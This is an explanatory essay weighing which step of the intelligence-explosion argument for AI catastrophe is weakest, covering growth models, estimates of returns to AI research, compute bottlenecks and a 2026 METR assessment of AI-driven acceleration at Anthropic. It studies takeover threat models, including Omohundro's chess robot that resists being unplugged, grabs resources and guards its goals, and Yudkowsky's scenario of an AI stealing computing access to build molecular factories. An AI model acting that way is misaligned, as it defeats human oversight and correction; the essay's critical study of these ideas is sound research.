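# Which step in the argument for AI catastrophe is weakest: self-improvement, goal stability or the scaling of intelligence?

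## What is the argument, and what are its three links?

According to the intelligence-explosion argument, an artificial intelligence that was good at improving AI would build a better AI, which would build a better one still, and these systems would soon far surpass human ability. If the resulting system had goals that conflict with human interests, nobody could stop it from pursuing them, and humanity would die out or survive with no say over its own future. The idea goes back to the 1950s and is still among the best-known reasons for thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

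Critics of the argument mostly agree that a step in it fails, but they disagree about which one. Some deny that self-improvement would keep producing further improvement for long. Some accept rapid improvement but doubt that intelligence would give a system power over eight billion people. Others ask why a system's goals should stay the same while everything else about it changes.

In numbered form, the argument runs:

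1. AI systems become able to do AI research at least as well as the people who do it now.
2. Each gain in AI capability makes the next gain come sooner.
3. Capability rises far above the human level, quickly, and this gives decisive power over humanity.
4. The system that has this power has goals that differ from what its developers intended, and that are disastrous for people.
5. Those goals survive the system's own improvement and resist correction.
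6. So the system acts on those goals, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

The dispute centres on three of these claims, the argument's *links*. Claim 2 is the *self-improvement link*, claim 3 is the *scaling link* and claim 5 is the *goal-stability link*. The remaining premises are open to challenge too, but a critic of the links can grant them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants claim 1, that AI may approach human intelligence, for the sake of argument and objects to the growth that is supposed to follow.

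The scaling link combines claims about how far capability can rise, how fast it can rise and how much power it gives. Someone could accept the first two and reject the third. Speed is also different from suddenness. A *discontinuity* is a rise in capability much larger than the earlier trend predicts for that period. Capability could pass far beyond the human level along a steep, steady curve without a discontinuity.

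### Where the steps come from

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, proposed putting a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and predicted an "explosion" at that point. Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it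 how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The most widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. This covers the self-improvement link and part of the scaling link, but Good does not argue in this passage that the later gains would be as large as the early ones.

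Good's article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he also saw the problem of goals. In the 1959 lecture he said that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". His famous line about the last invention that people need ever make applies only if the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Later authors often omit this condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

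The goal-stability link owes most to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example, in the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that plays chess. The robot has reason to improve its own software, because a better program performs better from then on. It also has reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it could no longer play, and to take resources from whoever has them. Finally, it has reason to keep its present goal, because a later version with a different goal would not serve the present one. Omohundro gives no growth rate, and the robot would be a problem even if it improved slowly.

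In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. He starts from AI at the human level, moves to AI more intelligent than any human, and ends with superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The last step depends on his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

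Chalmers also restated the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing. He starts with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and asks which other abilities rise with it. That question bears directly on the scaling link, because skill at programming might explode while skill at waging war or running an economy does not. He concludes only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to build it, or active prevention. He does not try to settle whether its arrival would be good or bad.

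In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how large the returns are when an AI puts its gains back into improving its own thinking. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on how many further neutrons each neutron yields on average. If the number is below one, the reaction dies away, and he called the AI equivalent an intelligence fizzle. If it is a little above one, the reaction grows steadily, much as the world economy has grown, and if it is far above one, the reaction explodes. In his explosive scenario, an AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals access to more computers, and is soon clever enough to order custom proteins from online laboratories and build molecular factories with them. He noted that people sometimes call this sort of scenario "AI-go-FOOM", and *foom* remains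 the informal name for a very fast intelligence explosion. He added in a footnote that whether foom would be good or bad depends strictly on the AI's goal system.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) linked rapid growth in machine intelligence to human defeat. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. If things go badly, the resulting systems can make humanity extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will. Bostrom had also argued in 2012 that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same intermediate ones, and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If he is right, a more intelligent system will not necessarily be kinder.

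These authors disagree widely about speed. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and he thinks it highly likely that takeoff will be one or the other. Chalmers claims only that each step after human-level AI will take no more than decades. Refuting the 18-month model therefore does little to weaken Chalmers's claim, but even if his claim is true, people might have time to react.

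More recent versions of the argument often treat an intelligence explosion as optional. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructed the standard argument from conversations among people who work on AI risk. In that argument, superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad by human standards, and the systems will be able to take control of the future from humans. They could gain that ability through an intelligence explosion, or by gradually accumulating power and resources because they are far more intelligent than people.

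### Two meanings of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers two different processes. In one, a program rewrites its own code, as Omohundro's chess robot and the AI in Yudkowsky's explosive scenario do. The strictest such design is the *Gödel machine* of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Its practical descendants use test scores instead of proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts to get language models, the technology behind chatbots, to improve themselves in this way. Improvement usually levels off quickly, and even the most sophisticated systems still depend on outside benchmarks and criteria written by people.

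In the other process, AI systems in a laboratory build their successors, and no program has to edit itself. The systems write code, run experiments and help train a new model, which then takes over the work. Good's paragraph fits this picture, as does Chalmers's chain of systems that each create the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses one term for both processes and observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of building its successor. Today's debate is mostly about this laboratory process.

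*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement in which progress keeps speeding up. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, and Ord explicitly includes cases where AI only multiplies the pace of progress or where the gains fizzle out.

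Two further terms help distinguish these cases. The *returns to research* (*r*) is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, a fully automated loop speeds up. A *bottleneck* is an input, such as computing power or experiment time, that limits progress no matter how much research labour a laboratory adds.

Evidence about a program improving itself does not apply well to a laboratory improving its models, or vice versa. The loops that Zhang and colleagues describe falter largely because models are unreliable at evaluating their own revisions. A laboratory has outside tests, human staff and fresh data, so this finding is weaker evidence against the self-improvement link than it first appears. But a laboratory also has to wait for chips and training runs, while a program that edits its own code could start at once.

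Goal stability also requires different things in the two processes. A program that edits itself might leave its goal unchanged if the goal is in an identifiable part of the code. A newly trained successor gets its goals from its training, so the older system must influence that training to pass on its own goals.

### Bad goals and stable goals

*Misaligned goals* are goals that differ from what the developers intended. Whether a system's goals are misaligned is a separate question from whether they last. Good wanted machines that serve human beings, and anyone who built one would hope that every later generation kept that aim. Chalmers suggests that if people create AI that values scientific progress, it will be natural for that AI to create successors that value it too. His proposal depends on goals staying stable across generations, but the same stability would also preserve a bad goal.

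Goals can also be both bad and unstable. *Goal drift* is change in what a system pursues, either over a long task or from one version to the next. Drift might remove a bad goal, but it might equally replace it with another bad one or wear away a good one. Refuting the goal-stability link therefore doesn't settle whether a system's goals are bad when it has the power to act on them. Grace's outline of the basic case contains no premise about goals surviving improvement.

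A system might also keep its goals intact through every upgrade and still let its developers change them on request.

### Three senses of "weakest"

The "weakest" link may mean the one least likely to hold if the earlier steps hold. Without that condition, someone might doubt a claim about the power of vastly superhuman systems only because they doubt that such systems will exist.

They may instead be asking which link has the least evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others, so each transition needs its own argument. A link can be probable even with almost no evidence for it, and thorough research can show that a link is probably false.

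Or they may be asking which link's failure would most weaken the conclusion. That depends partly on how many other pathways lead to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential transition lowers the risk from that pathway, but others may remain.

Suppose a forecaster studies extensive data on research productivity and gives the self-improvement link a 30% chance. Given that link, she puts the scaling link at 60%. Given both, she puts goal stability at 80%, but this is close to a guess because she has no data on systems that have gone through many rounds of improvement. (All these numbers are invented.) Self-improvement is her least probable link, and goal stability is her least supported. But she also expects human researchers to reach very powerful AI eventually without an intelligence explosion, and she thinks a system with bad goals could do its damage before those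 goals had time to drift. The catastrophe she has in mind still requires an AI with decisive power, so her conclusion would suffer most if the scaling link failed.

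## Does each improvement make the next one easier to find?

Each improvement probably doesn't make the next one easier to find. In most fields the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work, and most people who model AI research expect the same there. But once AI systems do the research, an improvement in AI software also lets a laboratory run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same computers. Progress speeds up if this extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty. So a critic can't refute the self-improvement link just by pointing out that ideas get harder to find.

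### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this balance in 1995, for whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) The central equation is:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

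With a fixed human staff, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. A field can keep growing steadily only by hiring.

If AI supplies all the labour, doubling the software's efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many researchers on the same computers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research, which economists can estimate from the record of human research.

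Suppose a laboratory's first doubling of A takes 6 months and λ is 1. If *r* is 1.2, β is about 0.83. After the first doubling, the laboratory has twice the labour, but the same percentage gain needs about 1.78 times the effort, so the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long (1.78/2), or 5.3 months. If *r* is 0.8, β is 1.25 and the same gain needs about 2.38 times the effort, so the next doubling takes about 1.19 times as long, or 7.1 months. In each case, the ratio is the same for every later doubling.

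| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 2 months | about 38 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | about 29 months | about 148 months |

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024. At *r* = 1.2, ideas are then more than 300 times harder to find, but the laboratory has 1,024 times the labour, so it makes progress about three times as fast as when it started.

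Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A larger λ makes either change sharper. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a version of this model that also includes computing power for experiments. Their middle assumptions lower λ, the exponent on labour, from 1 to 0.3. Ten doublings then take about 52 months at *r* = 1.2 and about 77 at *r* = 0.8, a much smaller gap than when λ is 1.

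### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from chess. Whenever developers update Stockfish, a free chess program, they estimate the gain in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1, but a true value above 1 would not be surprising.

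Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. The median estimates for these four fields all exceed 1. But for output in each field, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate over several years, and it measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. Each estimate amounts to updating a vague prior on a single data point, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result.

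Nicholas Bloom and colleagues earlier estimated a value of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI's replication gives about 0.25. Returns to effort seem far higher in software research than in research generally.

Eth and Davidson (2025) drew heavily on Epoch AI's figures to argue that *r* could be above 1 when AI takes over AI research. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate its value. They started from the figure estimated for computer vision, about 1.4, and adjusted it for the ways automated AI research would differ from the human research in the data.

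| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software yields more capable models as well as more copies | 2.8 |
| Laboratories also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to try ideas on | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

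The final figure depends heavily on judgement. For example, Davidson and Houlden double 1.4 to 2.8 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would give a final figure of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this uncertainty and give *r* a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

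Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* for language models directly in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. When they measure research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate is above 1, and higher than for computer vision or reinforcement learning. They also use figures from OpenAI since late 2022, a period in which its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. Weighting computing power at two thirds of research effort and staff at one third gives an *r* of about 0.96.

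Both measures of effort leave out relevant research. Language models rely on "residual connections", a design feature that came largely from work on computer vision, which a measure based on language papers doesn't include. Figures from one company leave out the academic research it builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*.

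So the published central estimates range from a little below 1 to somewhat above it, and they don't fully account for computing power. They don't justify either dismissing acceleration or assuming it.

### How much depends on r?

A high *r* at the start doesn't guarantee a long acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a ceiling and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. On their middle values, progress first speeds up and then begins to slow after training has become a few orders of magnitude more efficient. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

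Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling on software progress 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first AI that can fully automate AI research. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations and suppose that training such an AI takes about 10^28, which leaves four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as a person. They then add gains beyond the human level from better data and learning algorithms. They call the distance to the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty.

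From thousands of combinations of assumptions, "How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate. The paper credits half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its own progress to produce three years of AI progress.

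The model also includes a one-off jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that software progress becomes eight times faster, within a range of 2 to 32. At that speed, six years' worth of progress at the old pace would take nine months without any further acceleration. Much of the headline result therefore comes from automation speeding up research once, which falls short of the self-improvement claim.

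### Thorstad's doubts and the economists' reply

Thorstad offers five reasons to doubt the growth that an intelligence explosion needs. The claim that such growth will occur is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Physical limits eventually stop growth. Intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

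Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the remaining fish are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In chipmaking, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, even as chip capacity kept doubling about every two years. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI won't help, because the problems themselves are harder.

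He is right about the difficulty, but the growth model already includes it, as β. The outcome depends on whether β outweighs the growth in labour, and his chip example suggests that it doesn't. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. That gives an *r* of about 5. If AI could have supplied all the inputs to chip research and grown in proportion to chip capacity, research would have sped up enormously despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity. However, chipmakers also needed much more capital, and an AI that thinks faster would still need factories.

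Thorstad has a much stronger case when he questions how long rapid growth would last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed instead. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires growth to stay fast over many orders of magnitude, and evidence from one point on the curve can't show that it will.

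Thorstad makes this objection to Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance, even though Turing's design ability was, on Chalmers's account, only slightly different from average. As Thorstad points out, this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

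Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. He models the growth of an AI's intelligence as design effort divided by the system's resistance to improvement. He argues that this resistance could stay low for a long time, partly because a system could absorb far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that more data would help, but points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and hasn't become superintelligent.

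Davidson and Houlden disagree with Thorstad about physical limits less than they seem to. They hold the amount of hardware constant, so the heat and cost that now trouble chipmakers don't stop the intelligence explosion they describe. They also accept that software has a limit. Thorstad's objection still applies if that limit is close, and nobody has a good measurement of how close it is.

The demand for extraordinary evidence seems fair when an advocate predicts sustained acceleration to thousands of times the human level, but too strict for the claim that *r* is above 1 when automation begins. Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, and neither answer is extraordinary.

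Thorstad's last reason concerns what the model measures. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. Ord replies that Elo, the rating used for the games, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so each additional hundred points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. A linear rise in chess ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

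That reply doesn't explain away the results for weather or oil, and there is a more serious problem behind the dispute. In most of these models A is the efficiency of AI, so an explosion in A is an explosion in the quantity of labour. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably matter little. Greater intelligence might help research more than additional copies would, which would raise *r*. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r* if intelligence is the output to measure. Davidson and Houlden deal with this by converting gains in capability into an equivalent number of copies, and they admit that the conversion is speculative.

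### Environments and harder ideas

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea that a system can increase its intelligence on its own. He argues that intelligence depends on its environment, because a brain develops its abilities through a particular body, in a particular culture, on the problems it meets there. If he is right, improving the brain alone would soon stop helping.

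This is a good argument against a program that rewrites itself in isolation, but it applies less clearly to a laboratory. AI systems doing research there can run code, learn from experiments, and exchange results with thousands of other systems, so their environment could improve along with them. The parts that can't keep up, such as the number of experiments the computers can run, then become bottlenecks, and Chollet's objection depends on how much those bottlenecks matter.

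Some abilities may also lack a suitable training environment. Ord notes that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Without such a check, performance may level off. AI could then become extremely efficient at programming but remain a poor judge of which research is worth doing.

In a 2026 model that uses the economists' framework, Garicano and Imas treat ideas in AI research as probably getting harder to find. That would rule out the most favourable case for an explosion, in which discoveries get easier as AI improves. But Davidson and Houlden also assume that ideas get harder to find, since they make β positive. An automated loop would slow down only if this difficulty grew faster than the AI labour.

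### Can labour replace computing power?

Chip production and the wait to run experiments may determine whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. AI research needs computing power to test ideas, and having more or cleverer researchers doesn't give a laboratory more of it. If tests take up most of the work, a huge increase in labour would achieve little.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace workers with computing power. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more computing power per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output.

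For example, suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and labour increases 900-fold while computing power stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden's automated laboratory gets this increase by replacing each person with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times faster. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 240-fold. If σ is 1, it rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no further increase in labour could take it beyond double.

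Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for an explosion depend on σ when hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, *r* only has to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ equals 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research must be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since a constant team of humans would then be enough to start an explosion.

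They then estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They look at how much computing power per employee the companies used as the price of computing power fell relative to wages.

Computing power became much cheaper, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. On this reading, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power are strong substitutes.

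But the leading models also grew, and a test at close to full size now takes far more computing power than it did in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, whose input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those experiments became more expensive even relative to wages. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

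The same 27 observations thus give opposite answers. This contrast survives most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, though they report that it survives all of them. With DeepMind alone, for example, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculate the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1. The evidence for easy substitution therefore depends on how that price is calculated.

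Another reason to distrust the higher estimate is that taking the size of the largest models into account changes the result completely. If raw computing power were the right input, the result should hardly change. But the lower estimate rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed one third of what it used for training, for every company and every year. They got that fraction from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the second model depends on that number.

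The lower estimate is also hard to reconcile with the observed rate of software progress. If the number of large experiments stayed flat and extra staff could not make up for it, total research effort hardly grew in those ten years. Software should then have improved more and more slowly as ideas got harder to find. The evidence is weak, but Ho and Whitfill consider it consistent with a constant rate of progress, or even with a recent acceleration. So either extra staff did help, or the data on experiments are wrong.

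In a middle case, σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and they use that share as its weight in research. Labour's weight is then one third, so they divide the estimates of *r* by three, which puts all of them below 1.

Davidson and Houlden also adjust for fixed computing power, but their adjustment only lowers *r* from 4 to 3. They argue that the largest experiments matter most, and that laboratories have not been able to run more of those in recent years anyway. Using Ho and Whitfill's adjustment instead would lower the final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5.

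Some evidence supports the smaller allowance. Davidson and Houlden report that the forecasting project *AI 2027* interviewed AI researchers, who thought they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Taken literally, this gives computing power a weight of about 0.22 instead of 0.67, and *r* would fall by only about a fifth. But these are researchers' guesses about their own work, and cutting a team's computing power differs from giving the team 900 times the labour.

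If AI systems became better than human researchers at predicting from a small test how an idea will work in a large model, they could make more progress with the same computers. But if ideas keep failing when laboratories scale them up, even excellent researchers will have to wait for large tests. The need for large tests is the objection to the self-improvement link that is most likely to succeed, because it could bring *r* below 1 even if software research is as productive as its most optimistic observers think.

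### How short can each cycle get?

The growth equation also leaves out the time that each round of improvement takes, so a better system starts contributing at once. In the example with *r* at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 55 months, at which point A would be infinite (a *vertical asymptote*). Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, since they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

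Ord turns this into a mathematical result. He calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the *generation time*. If every cycle must take at least, say, one month, at most 55 cycles fit into 55 months. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however large those gains are.

Reaching a vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and the next takes one year because the AI now runs twice as fast. The one after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote.

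Whether capability reaches an asymptote depends on how fast the cycles shorten, and hardly at all on the size of each gain. Adding the same fixed amount in every cycle produces an asymptote if the cycles shorten fast enough, while even multiplying capability by a larger factor each time won't produce one if they shorten too slowly or not at all.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fast cycles cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else changed. He expects progress to speed up while the cycles shorten, settle into fast but steady exponential growth, and then level off.

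This rules out less than it seems to. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability would literally become infinite. Growth can also keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. If a system's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually overtake any exponential curve but still be finite at every date.

His result does make an explosion harder to recognise in advance. Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the process, so measuring returns over part of it can neither confirm nor rule out an asymptote. That supports Thorstad's complaint about arguing from a single point on the curve, but it applies equally to a critic who measures an *r* of 0.9 today and concludes that no explosion will happen.

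A loop that never accelerates could also be dangerous. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times faster than humans alone would have managed, and the speedup stayed at ten times, each year would bring a decade of progress. Safety research and governments would have to keep up with that pace even if the self-improvement step turned out to be false.

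## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at one company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic for 11 weeks. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until the previous autumn, and that AI was probably the main reason. The self-improvement step in the argument also requires the faster pace to produce models that raise the pace again, and METR measured only one rise.

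### What the laboratories report

Until METR's visit, the public relied mostly on the companies' own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will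 have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

The share of work done by AI is a poor measure of how much faster a project goes. Suppose AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace. The project would take 74% of the usual time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, including steps that hold up everything else. But AI can also help people with the work they still lead, and most of the gain at Anthropic seems to have come from that.

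### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of code changes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

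METR explains that a large acceleration would have seemed unlikely beforehand, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to make up for these limits.

The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

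This result depends partly on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, thezvi, that they also rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise kept to its old trend. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

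The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To put easy and hard tests on one scale, an analyst must also assume how task difficulty is distributed. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent gains look larger. Different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

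Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. This may be because Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025, a possibility METR lists among the reasons its own estimate could be too high. A company catching up with its rivals will seem to accelerate even if the field as a whole does not.

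METR's overall judgement is based on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. So some acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

#### How much of it is due to AI?

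METR is confident that Anthropic didn't get the extra speed by expanding its computing power for training faster than before. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times the old rate, as estimated, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so colleagues left some ideas untested, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

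METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration when it began in late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of it now. Either those other causes have faded while AI's contribution grew, or the pace rose further during the year. A single average rate since October 2025 can't show which happened, and the second would be much better evidence for the self-improvement link.

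Employees describe far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In its own randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a good reason not to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

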